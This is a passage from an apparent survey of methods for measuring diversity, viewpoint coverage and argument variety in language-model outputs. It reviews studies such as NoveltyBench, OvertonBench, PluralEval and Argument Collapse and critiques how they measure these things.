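A later test used a language model as the main rater. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) studied a task in which a model writes everyday sentences containing given words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". Each set had four sentences. They made good sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases, and made poor sets by asking for illogical sentences, shuffling the nouns or shuffling all the words.

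The researchers then asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse of two sets, but it picked whichever came second 87% of the time, so they had it score the diversity of each set from 1 to 5 instead. They compared only sets of similar quality and counted how often each measure rated the same set as more diverse as GPT-4o did. Random guessing would agree with GPT-4o 50% of the time.

| Measure | All pairs | Good sentences | Poor sentences |
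|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, three-word phrases | 48% | 74% | 28% |
| Vendi score of order 0.5, word overlap | 49% | 74% | 29% |
| Mean distance, embeddings | 77% | 72% | 81% |
| Chamfer Distance, embeddings | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| Vendi score of order 0.5, embeddings | 81% | 80% | 81% |

These results are for sentences by GPT-4-turbo. Two other models gave a similar pattern with smaller gaps. The two Vendi scores use the same formula and differ only in how they measure similarity, yet one agrees with GPT-4o in 81% of cases and the other in 49%. When similarity is measured with embeddings, changing the formula shifts agreement by only a few points. At least for this task, the choice of similarity measure matters far more than the choice of formula.

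The word-based scores did worse than guessing on poor sentences because shuffling breaks up repeated phrases. GPT-4o had instructions not to treat nonsense as diversity. Embeddings did well, but nonsense still raised their scores. Across quality levels, mean embedding distance rose from 27 for ordinary sentences to 42 for illogical ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The other measures also tended to give poor sets higher scores.

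The advantage of embeddings also varied with the task. When models had to explain why a statement makes no sense, Self-BLEU and the Vendi score with embeddings both agreed with GPT-4o in 77% of cases. When models had to relate two concepts, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o in 60% of cases and the Vendi score with embeddings in 67%.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of five trained annotators on 70 pairs of good sets and found 80.6% agreement. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so this figure could hardly have been much higher. No one checked the poor sets this way, so the results for them depend on GPT-4o having applied its instructions as people would.

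### A different question for each kind of request

Each of these measures applies the same definition of difference to every prompt. Jain and colleagues instead tell an LLM judge which difference matters for each of their eight kinds of request.

To test this, they showed 22 professional data labellers 105 pairs of answers by GPT-4o. Half saw the definition of meaningful difference for that kind of request. The other half were asked only whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different. The majority votes of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the definitions mostly match people's own sense of meaningful difference.

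The next table compares several measures with the majority vote of the labellers who had no definitions. "Words" is the share of words that appear in only one of the two answers. The judges are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, in that order.

| Kind of request | What should differ | Words | Embeddings | NoveltyBench classifier | Guided LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | nothing | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
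| Several correct answers | the answer | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Random choice | the option | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Problem with one solution | the method | – | – | – | – |
| Open problem or design | the strategy | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83, 1.00, 0.83 |
| Encyclopedia question | the factual perspective | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76, 0.87, 0.87 |
| Creative writing | creative elements, such as theme or structure | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.74, 0.67, 0.87 |
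| Advice or opinion | the view | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| All kinds | | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 |

A measure based on gzip compression came last overall, with 0.28. The fourth row is empty because several labellers didn't know enough mathematics to compare solutions, so Jain and colleagues dropped those pairs. The results therefore don't show whether people and judges agree about mathematical methods.

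The judges' lead is large overall but disappears for some kinds. In creative writing, embeddings agreed with people better than two of the three judges did. People also agreed with each other least there, in 74% of comparisons, against 85% to 99% for the other kinds. Each kind has only 15 pairs, so one or two pairs can change a score a lot. If people call eight pairs the same and seven different, a judge that misses one of the differing pairs scores 0.87 instead of 1.00, and one that misses two scores 0.76.

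The comparison also favours measures with yes-or-no outputs. People voted yes or no, so a judge that always agrees with the majority scores 1.00. Embedding distances rank the pairs more finely and, as with the sets that crowdworkers wrote, can't score above 0.87 without ties. If only one pair out of 15 differs, the limit is 0.43, which happens to be the embeddings' score for requests with one correct answer. It would have been fairer to compare the share of pairs that each measure classifies correctly at its best cut-off. The advantage for yes-or-no measures doesn't explain the NoveltyBench classifier's score of 0.60, since its output is also yes or no. The classifier scored lowest, 0.13, on the kind of request for which Jain and colleagues took all their prompts from NoveltyBench itself.

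It also helped the judges that the researchers told them which kind of request each prompt was, and that for two thirds of the pairs, GPT-4o had written the answers with instructions based on the same definitions. Those pairs may have been unusually clear cases. The results support using guided judges for factual and advice questions, but give little reason to prefer a judge to embeddings for stories and poems.

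### Asking models for the right difference

Jain and colleagues used their definitions to request variety as well as to measure it. They gave 344 prompts to five models and collected five answers per prompt. They used a general instruction to give "different" responses and a task-specific instruction that named the difference, such as solving the same problem with another strategy. Each model first had to classify the request itself.

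To count different answers, the researchers link each pair of answers that a judge calls equivalent and then count the separate clusters. This can merge answers that differ. If a judge finds closing the city centre at weekends equivalent both to closing it fully and to leaving it open, all three answers form one cluster. The NoveltyBench procedure could put the same three answers in one group or two, depending on their order and on which group member it happens to pick.

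For questions with one correct answer, the general instructions produced about two different answers on average, so at least one had to be wrong. With the task-specific instruction, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave one answer. For mathematics problems, the general instructions produced no real variety in method, while the specific ones produced two or three strategies. Specific instructions also increased variety on open-ended requests in all five models. They made no clear difference when a prompt asked for one of several correct answers or for a random choice, presumably because models can easily guess what "different" means there.

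The gains depended on the model classifying the kind of request. The three commercial models matched the researchers' classification for 82% to 86% of prompts, compared with 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 46% for Mistral-7B, the two smaller open-weight models.

The design partly guarantees these results, because the instructions named the same features that the judges then checked. The results show that models can follow the definitions. It is less certain whether users would find the answers more useful, because the labellers saw only a small sample.

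Quality often seems to fall as variety rises, and Jain and colleagues argue that poor measurement explains part of this. When they measured diversity by word overlap and quality with a general reward model, GPT-4o's quality fell clearly as diversity rose. The drop became negligible when they used the guided judges for diversity and had an LLM grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a checklist for that prompt. The smaller models still showed a more noticeable drop. A five-point scale may hide moderate losses if most answers already meet the checklist.

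### Counting only usable answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, include quality in their measure of diversity. They define effective semantic diversity as the number of different valid outputs divided by the total number of outputs. They tested it mainly on computer programs, because a computer can check whether programs are valid and whether they differ. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two programs are equivalent if they return the same results on all the test inputs, even if their code is different.

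Suppose a base model writes ten programs. Three run, and each does something different, so the model's score is 3/10 = 0.3. A preference-tuned model writes ten programs in a much more uniform style. Nine run, and they do five different things between them, so its score is 0.5. The tuned model's programs are more repetitive, but they give a user five different working programs instead of three.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They collected 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks from versions of Llama models with different training, and had the models write stories for 100 prompts. For stories, GPT-4.1 mini judged quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1, and the distance between two stories was:

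d = quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

The table compares preference-tuned versions (including those trained with reinforcement learning) to versions trained only on example answers. The figures are effect sizes in standard deviations, and a positive figure means the preference-tuned versions scored higher.

| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
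| Variety of program structure | −1.30 | – |
| Variety measured by a model, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference tuning made programs look more alike but increased the variety of working ones. The gain came entirely from having more programs that ran, since among valid programs the preference-tuned versions produced more duplicates (−1.31). In stories, preference tuning made the wording more varied, but the judge found the content more alike.

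Quality has a large effect on the score in these formulas. If stories each have a quality of 0.4 and a dissimilarity of 0.8, the distance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.13. With a quality of 0.9 and a dissimilarity of 0.4, it is 0.32. The second set is half as varied but scores two and a half times as high. That is reasonable for a measure of usefulness, but a rise in the score doesn't show that a model has become less repetitive.

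For programs, Shypula and colleagues also use a version that averages over pairs, which counts a pair as different if one program works and the other fails. Suppose five programs work identically and five crash. There is only one usable behaviour, but 25 of the 45 pairs count as different, for a score of 0.56. Ten working programs split evenly between two behaviours would get the same score. Dividing the number of distinct valid behaviours by the number of programs avoids this problem, giving 0.1 for the first set and 0.2 for the second.

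Outside programming, someone also has to decide which answers are good enough, and automatic judges may be unreliable at this. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of that drop is expected, because any imperfect score is less accurate at ranking answers that are nearly equal. It still matters for diversity, because a judge that favours one of several equally good answers would push a model towards that answer and score the others lower than people do.

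### How repetitive models are compared with people

Preference tuning can increase a model's usable variety and still leave it repetitive. Zhang and colleagues tested only models, mostly from 2024, that had been through preference tuning or similar fine-tuning. They used 100 prompts of their own and 1,000 from real conversations.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
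| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but many of them were poor, so its utility was low. The small Gemma model had the highest utility, ahead of the larger Gemma models. Shypula and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models had slightly higher effective diversity. The two teams used different tasks and judges of quality, so the effect of model size remains unclear.

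NoveltyBench includes a human comparison in which eight of its researchers each answered the team's own 100 prompts once. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different models, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers shown in the paper. The eight people all worked or studied at one institution, so they were not a varied group, but their answers were still more diverse than eight separate answers from any of the three leading models in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one person would probably name the same car every time. The fair comparison is therefore between a model and a population, and it matters if millions of people ask the same model. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three models' answers were about as diverse as the human group's. The models could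 therefore produce this variety, but they rarely did when each answer came from a new conversation.

Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with. Some of their evidence for repetition doesn't need that comparison, such as two Qwen models giving exactly the same motto for a self-help page, but their other figures are harder to interpret. For each request, they pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that this number would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable and 1 if no two models gave similar answers. No one knows what it would be for 25 independent human writers.

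People might also favour the river as a metaphor for time, since it goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they left the data out because they suspected that language models had written most of the crowdworkers' answers. Researchers can use arguments that people have already made as a reference for debates, but few other kinds of request have one.

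Schaeffer and colleagues also show that rewording a prompt can increase the diversity of embeddings much more than the diversity of labelled ideas. They repeated their twelve requests for metaphors with reworded prompts, such as one that cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés. They measured the embeddings with effective rank, an effective number of directions in which the answers vary, calculated from eigenvalues much as the Vendi Score is. The poet prompt raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labeller could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the labeller could not classify 39% to 45% of answers under the strongest rewordings, compared with 20% under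 the plain prompt, so the labels may have missed some of the new ideas.

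## Do the answers represent different stances and viewpoints?

For a contested question, such as whether to close the city centre to cars, the most obvious thing to label is stance, meaning which side an answer takes and how strongly. Labelling two sides is easier than labelling dozens of metaphors. Deciding what mix of sides a good set of answers should contain is harder.

### Labelling the side

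A person or an LLM judge reads each answer and marks it as for, against or neither. The "neither" option is needed because a chatbot may describe both sides without choosing one. With only two options, the labeller would have to record a preference that the answer doesn't express.

*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) used these labels for Reddit posts about data centres. It reports agreement between labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

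κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 80% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. The best of four language models had an average kappa just above 0.6 with two human reviewers, whose kappa with each other was 0.786. Labels of that quality can support a comparison of thousands of posts, but they are risky for small sets. Among the eight answers about the city centre, mislabelling one opponent of closure would raise the majority from 75% to 88%.

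Concessions are a common source of error. "Shops may lose some trade, but the air would be cleaner" supports closure, although its first half is a point for the other side. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from Reddit discussions and the debating site Kialo, reports that language models misread such sentences and overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains. A judge that overestimates the number of viewpoints would inflate a diversity score.

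### From labels to a score

The simplest scores are the share of the largest side and the entropy of the shares. Both treat an even split as the most diverse, and neither takes account of reasons:

| Eight answers | Largest side | Entropy of the sides | Different arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean air, 2 safety, 2 lost trade | 75% | 0.81 bits | 3 |
| 4 clean air, 4 lost trade | 50% | 1 bit | 2 |

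The second set gets the best possible stance score for two sides, even though everyone on each side gives the same reason. Someone preparing for a debate would learn more from the first set. *Argument Collapse* (2026) therefore also compares the reasons that people and models give for the same main claim.

To account for how strongly each answer takes a side, a labeller can place the answers on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly for) and calculate the standard deviation. Two answers at −2 and two at 2 have a standard deviation of 2. Two milder answers at −1 and two at 1 are just as evenly split, but their standard deviation is 1.

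A different approach is to compare the answers with the opinions of a population. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some news researchers use for this, becomes infinite if the answers leave out a view that some people hold. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2

With logarithms to base 2, Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If residents are evenly split on closing the city centre, the original eight answers score 0.05, and eight answers that all support closure score 0.31.

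### Covering every view or matching a population

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two targets. Overton pluralism requires a model to present every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable. Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose 80% of residents want full closure, 15% want no closure and 5% want closure only at weekends. The table compares two sets of ten answers. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, so 0 is a perfect match.

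| Full, none, weekends | Views covered | Distance from residents |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.40 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.05 |

The first set includes every view but greatly exaggerates support for the rarer ones. The second is close to public opinion but leaves one view out. The first set is more useful to a resident who wants to know the options, and the second is more useful to a researcher using a model to simulate a survey.

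Coverage also doesn't require the answers to differ. A model could list all three views in one answer and repeat that answer word for word ten times. Coverage would be complete, but any measure of difference between the outputs would be at its minimum.

### Viewpoints from people's votes

Measuring coverage requires a list of the viewpoints that exist. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had participants produce the list, in a benchmark called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions about politics or personal values. For each question, participants:

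- wrote a short opinion of their own;
- rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their view;
- voted on at least ten opinions written by others.

A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the model's answer is at least 4. The model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. Another version of the score gives larger groups more weight.

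The unweighted and weighted scores can differ a lot. On whether to regulate carbon emissions strictly, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* shows a group of 49 people who wanted strict rules, a group of 8 who wanted none, and a group of 3 who wanted rules balanced against economic growth. The full data also contain a fourth group. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only the group of 49, and Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only the group of 3. Both models had an unweighted score of 0.25 because each satisfied one group out of four. When the groups were weighted by size, o4-mini scored 0.80 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.05.

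Average coverage was 0.39 after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, and the eight models ranged only from 0.35 to 0.42. Coverage was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it. On gun control, seven of the eight answers satisfied none of the six groups. Average weighted coverage was 0.48, less than the 0.52 that a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question.

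That last result may partly reflect how the benchmark measures coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered if most people who hold it feel represented, but in practice they use the average rating. If six people give ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.83, so the viewpoint counts as missed. A group of one needs only a single high rating. Each question had about 60 participants, and the program divided them into as many as 19 groups, some with only one person. On universal basic income, three models earned a sixth of the possible unweighted score from a group of one person (1.7% of the participants).

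The groups seem to reflect real disagreement. People approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But some gap was likely, because the groups were based on those same votes.

Coverage also differs from neutrality, since a bland answer can avoid taking sides and leave everyone feeling unrepresented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more politically slanted in an earlier study (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). With only seven models, that could easily be chance. Topic also mattered, as o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions and the lowest weighted coverage on the others.

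Because human ratings are expensive, the team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them on the political questions. Its average error was 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the same person's ratings of the other seven answers. The team reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted model scores, but they calculated it by replacing one model's ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation almost inevitable. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the human ones gives a correlation of 0.26, or 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose coverage Gemini greatly overestimated. The automated version therefore needs more testing before anyone uses it to rank models.

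### Viewpoints from online discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its viewpoints from about 1,200 existing Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes instead of recruiting participants. Its framework, PluralEval, splits each comment into single opinions, clusters them and summarizes each cluster as one viewpoint. It then asks a model for a number of different opinions in one response, and an LLM judge checks which of the crowd's viewpoints appear. Recall is the share of the crowd's viewpoints that the model mentions, and precision is the share of the model's opinions that match one of those viewpoints.

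Splitting texts into single opinions helps because one answer can contain several. *More Is Not More* (2026) splits simulated opinions this way before counting clusters and calculating a Vendi Score.

Mundada and colleagues found that models cover fewer viewpoints when the user has stated a belief, because they leave out opposing views. In a related test, GPT-4.1 had to identify which of two opinions had received more votes. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included the user's belief. Someone who wants to know what other people think may therefore get a narrower answer if they reveal their own opinion.

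Peer reviewers asked how reliable the matching was. In a check of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time, and most of its errors came from being too lenient and matching slightly different opinions on the same topic. Mundada and colleagues reply that this leniency affects every model, so comparisons still hold. But they hold only if it affects every model equally, and a model that gives vague opinions could gain more from a lenient judge than one that gives precise ones.

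The choice of judge also strongly affects absolute scores. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its evaluation using other models to judge whether a response expressed each viewpoint. One method averaged 31.4 in one configuration and 60.3 in another, although the same method scored best in every configuration. A statement such as "the model covers 60% of viewpoints" therefore means little unless it names the judge.

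### Many aspects, few perspectives

A set of answers can cover every topic that people raise and still approach the subject in only one way. If every answer about the city centre gave one sentence each to air, safety and trade, the set would cover three topics, but none of the answers would express the view of a shopkeeper worried only about trade.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured this with Goodreads book reviews. For each book, they clustered the sentences of 1,000 human reviews into aspects, such as a comment on the plot. They then grouped the reviews by how often each aspect appeared, which gave five clusters that they call perspectives. They checked which aspects and perspectives appeared in model-written reviews and in held-out human reviews. Some prompts asked the model to write as a particular persona.

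| Source of reviews | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered | Perspectives found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 41.4% | 35.9% | 1.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, personas | 65.5% | 50.4% | 2.46 |
| Gemini 2.5, plain prompt | 71.8% | 28.5% | 1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5, personas | 97.9% | 33.8% | 1.64 |
| OLMo-2-1B, higher temperature | 83.8% | 51.6% | 2.52 |
| People | – | 97.6% | 4.88 |

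With personas, Gemini mentioned almost every aspect but covered only a third of the perspectives. GPT-4.1 mini mentioned far fewer aspects but combined them in more ways, so the two measures rank the models differently. Star ratings show a similar loss of range. With personas, GPT-4.1 mini gave books 3.48 stars on average, close to the human 3.52, but it gave too few very high or very low ratings, so its standard deviation was 0.70 compared with 1.30 for people.

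The perspective figures are less certain than the aspect figures. Majer and colleagues tested the aspects by asking GPT-4.1 to find one misplaced sentence among five, which it did in 72% to 95% of cases, but that test did not cover the five perspectives. They also describe each review by sentence counts rather than shares, so the perspectives may partly separate long reviews from short ones. Models that write reviews of similar length would then seem to have fewer perspectives.

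### Coverage without categories

Clustering opinions and clustering reviews both group human responses before checking coverage. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) skip that step and compare outputs with individual human responses. They embed all the texts and set a radius equal to the median distance from a human response to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour. A model covers a human response if at least one of the model's outputs lies within that radius of the response. A second score, the in-boundary rate, is the share of the model's outputs that lie within the radius of at least one human response.

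In one example, people suggest four uses for a rope: two versions of lassoing cattle, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Its ideas match three of the four human responses, so coverage is 0.75. Two of its three ideas are within the boundary, so the in-boundary rate is 0.67. The lash lowers that rate even though it is a workable idea, because the rate measures how typical the outputs are, not how good. Popular ideas also add more to coverage, since lassoing counts twice.

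Yang and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks. To set a fair standard, they ran the same calculation with a second, equal-sized group of human responses.

| | Uses for a rope | Ten unrelated words | Harry Potter stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models | 0.352 | 0.386 | 0.467 |
| Coverage, other people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-boundary rate, models | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.966 |
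| In-boundary rate, other people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

Models' responses fell outside the human range less often than people's did, but covered about half as much of that range or less. The gap in coverage was largest for unusual human responses. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage of uses for a rope from 0.208 to 0.495 and lowered the share of responses within the human range from 0.971 to 0.917.

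The size of the gap depends on the radius. For rope uses, models reached 21% of human-level coverage with a small radius and 60% with a large one. The matches are also looser for long texts. Human annotators and LLM judges judged 77% of the matched rope uses clearly similar, but only 32% of the matched story passages had clearly similar events. The story comparison has another weakness, because the models wrote complete short stories from a prompt, while the human texts were short pieces that fans had published online without that prompt.

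Nobody has shown that this method works for stance. Embeddings may place an answer that supports closing the city centre near one that opposes it, because both discuss cars, shops and streets. The method would then count the opposing view as covered. It suits tasks where researchers can't list the important differences in advance, but measuring opinions would also require checking that matched texts take the same side.

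### What a human reference leaves out

Using people as the standard makes the score depend on which views the sample happens to include. With 60 participants per question, a view held by 2% of the population has a 30% chance of not appearing. A model that mentions a view missing from the sample gets no credit for it, and would score lower on a measure of precision.

Majer and colleagues and Yang and colleagues deal with part of this problem by comparing the model with a second human sample. If another group of people covers 89% of the reference and a model covers 35%, the small size of the reference can't explain the difference. But if both groups of people come from the same website, both will lack the views missing from that site. One of PluralEval's reviewers pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and that the site is ideologically skewed. Mundada and colleagues agreed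 to describe their results as specific to the platform, and replied that others can apply the framework to new sources. The narrower description makes the claims more accurate, but someone would still have to collect the missing views.

Online activity is an even weaker guide to how common a view is. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, less than a third of posts were against data centres, but they drew about 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favour. Votes and comments measure what attracts attention, so researchers need a representative survey to match public opinion.

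Poole-Dayan and colleagues follow a definition under which an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition lets in popular mistakes, though they reduce this problem by choosing questions that facts alone can't settle. PluralEval's economics threads aren't limited to such questions, so a model could lose coverage for leaving out a common error.

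Finally, a "human" reference may contain machine-written text. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a language model to write the first statements that participants voted on for the 45 non-political questions. Majer and colleagues avoid this problem by using reviews from 2017 or earlier. Summarizing people's opinions with a model can also underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented self-described minority opinions less well than the rest. PluralEval summarizes each cluster separately, which should reduce this risk if minority opinions get their own clusters.

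Another reviewer objected that nobody had checked whether people see responses with higher PluralEval scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know all the viewpoints to judge this. OvertonBench avoids the problem by asking people only about their own view. Its ratings are therefore more direct evidence of whether people feel represented, though only for its US participants. Poole-Dayan and colleagues themselves call such scores "situated measures, not universal truths".

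## Do the answers give different reasons?

Stance labels ignore reasons. To compare those, researchers have to find the reasons in each text and decide which ones are the same.

### From essays to a unique rate

*Argument Collapse* does this for essays by people and by models. People wrote 1,039 short essays for 195 New York Times debates and 448 longer essays for 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. Five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote essays on the same questions.

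An LLM judge first reads each essay and writes down its main argument (the overall claim it defends) and its sub-arguments (the reasons it gives for that claim). One of the researchers checked this step on 30 human essays and found that all 30 main arguments and all 134 sub-arguments were in the essays, and that no important reason was missing.

The judge then compares each pair of main arguments from the same debate and labels them equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. It does the same for sub-arguments. The researchers count the first two labels as a match. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs by hand, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.61 on the four labels and 0.80 on match or no match. On match or no match, the judge agreed with each researcher on 93% of pairs.

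The last step is to calculate the unique rate, the share of arguments that have no match. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the formula gives the share to expect in a random sample of m arguments:

Uₘ = (1/n) · Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of others that match argument i, and C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose nine people answer a question, and one of their arguments matches exactly one other. In a sample of five that includes this argument, the other four come from the remaining eight. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose them, and C(7, 4) = 35 of these avoid the match. The argument's chance of being unique in the sample is therefore 35/70, or one half.

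Comparisons need samples of equal size because some methods produce more text than others. In *More Is Not More*, models without a persona produced 338 opinions per question and models with detailed personas produced 204. But in samples of the same size, the models with personas produced 13% to 61% more kinds of opinion.

The unique rate does not measure how many different arguments a set contains. The original eight answers about the city centre contain three arguments, but their unique rate is 0 because every argument appears at least twice. A set with seven answers about clean air and one about lost trade contains only two arguments but has a unique rate of 12.5%. In samples of five answers, the original set has the higher rate, which averages 23%, compared with 12.5% for the other set.

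### People repeat each other less than models do

In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. In the magazine forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers also made that argument, while others wrote about cultural differences, religious purification and the futility of trying to control suburban life.

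The models could have seen the older debates in training, so the researchers looked separately at the six most recent magazine forums, all published after Gemini's training cutoff. The gap was smaller but still large, at 84.0% for people and 35.6% for models.

The 3.4% is based on one representative main argument per model. Each model wrote as many essays as there were human writers, and the researchers picked the representative argument from those essays, which removes most of the variety within each model. Suppose every model makes the same argument in 60% of its essays and a different one-off argument in each of the rest. The five representative arguments would all match, for a unique rate of 0, but five randomly chosen essays, one from each model, would have a unique rate of about 42%. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models' typical answers coincide, but weaker evidence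 of how varied a single model's essays are.

People who defend different claims naturally give different reasons, so the researchers also compared sub-arguments in 16 debates where at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. In these debates, 41.0% of human sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. If only equivalent sub-arguments count as a match, the figures are 94.9% and 60.6%. The gap in percentage points is about the same, but the human rate is 1.6 times the models' rate instead of 4.5 times. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report which labels count as a match.

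People and models also gave different kinds of reasons. People cited specific cases, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, or proposed specific measures, such as physically separated bicycle lanes. Models more often cited unnamed research or recommended that institutions be independent. Vague reasons overlap with more of the other reasons than specific ones do, so some of the models' apparent repetition may come from vagueness.

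In another test, the researchers gave each model a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked it for an essay from that writer's point of view. On average, 18.4% of sub-arguments were unique when one model wrote for different people, compared with 6.8% when different models wrote for the same person.

### Asking for varied essays

The researchers also asked each model to write a set of essays in one response and to vary the claims and reasons as widely as possible. The share of main arguments that were unique within a model's set rose to 45% for GPT-5.5, 53% for MiniMax M2.7, 58% for Claude Opus 4.7, 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparable human figure is 62%. This is slightly below the earlier 65.3% because it uses all the writers in each debate instead of samples of up to five.

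Such instructions do not always help this much. In *More Is Not More*, telling models to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. The model wrote each answer separately and couldn't see its earlier answers, which probably explains the difference.

Gemini's essays repeated each other less than the human essays did, but they covered only 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made. The other models covered 50% to 55%. A model can score high on uniqueness, which compares its essays with each other, by making many arguments that no human writer made. Those arguments don't raise its coverage, which compares its essays with the human ones. *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (2023) found a milder version of this gap in older models, which gave opinions similar to people's but covered slightly fewer of them.

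Together, the five models covered 73.9% of the human arguments. They covered 98.1% of those made by several people and 67.8% of those made by only one. The models also shared arguments that no human writer had made. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five generated the argument that the arrival of technology workers was a necessary corrective for public services. An argument that appears only once in each model's set can therefore still appear in all five sets.

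Stance gives a third result. In 97 debates with two clear sides, the judge labelled which side each essay took and how strongly:

| | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Strong stance on either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.7% | 43.1% | 7.2% | 76.1% |
| Models, plain question | 56.1% | 34.5% | 9.4% | 63.4% |
| Models, asked for variety | 49.6% | – | – | 66.4% |

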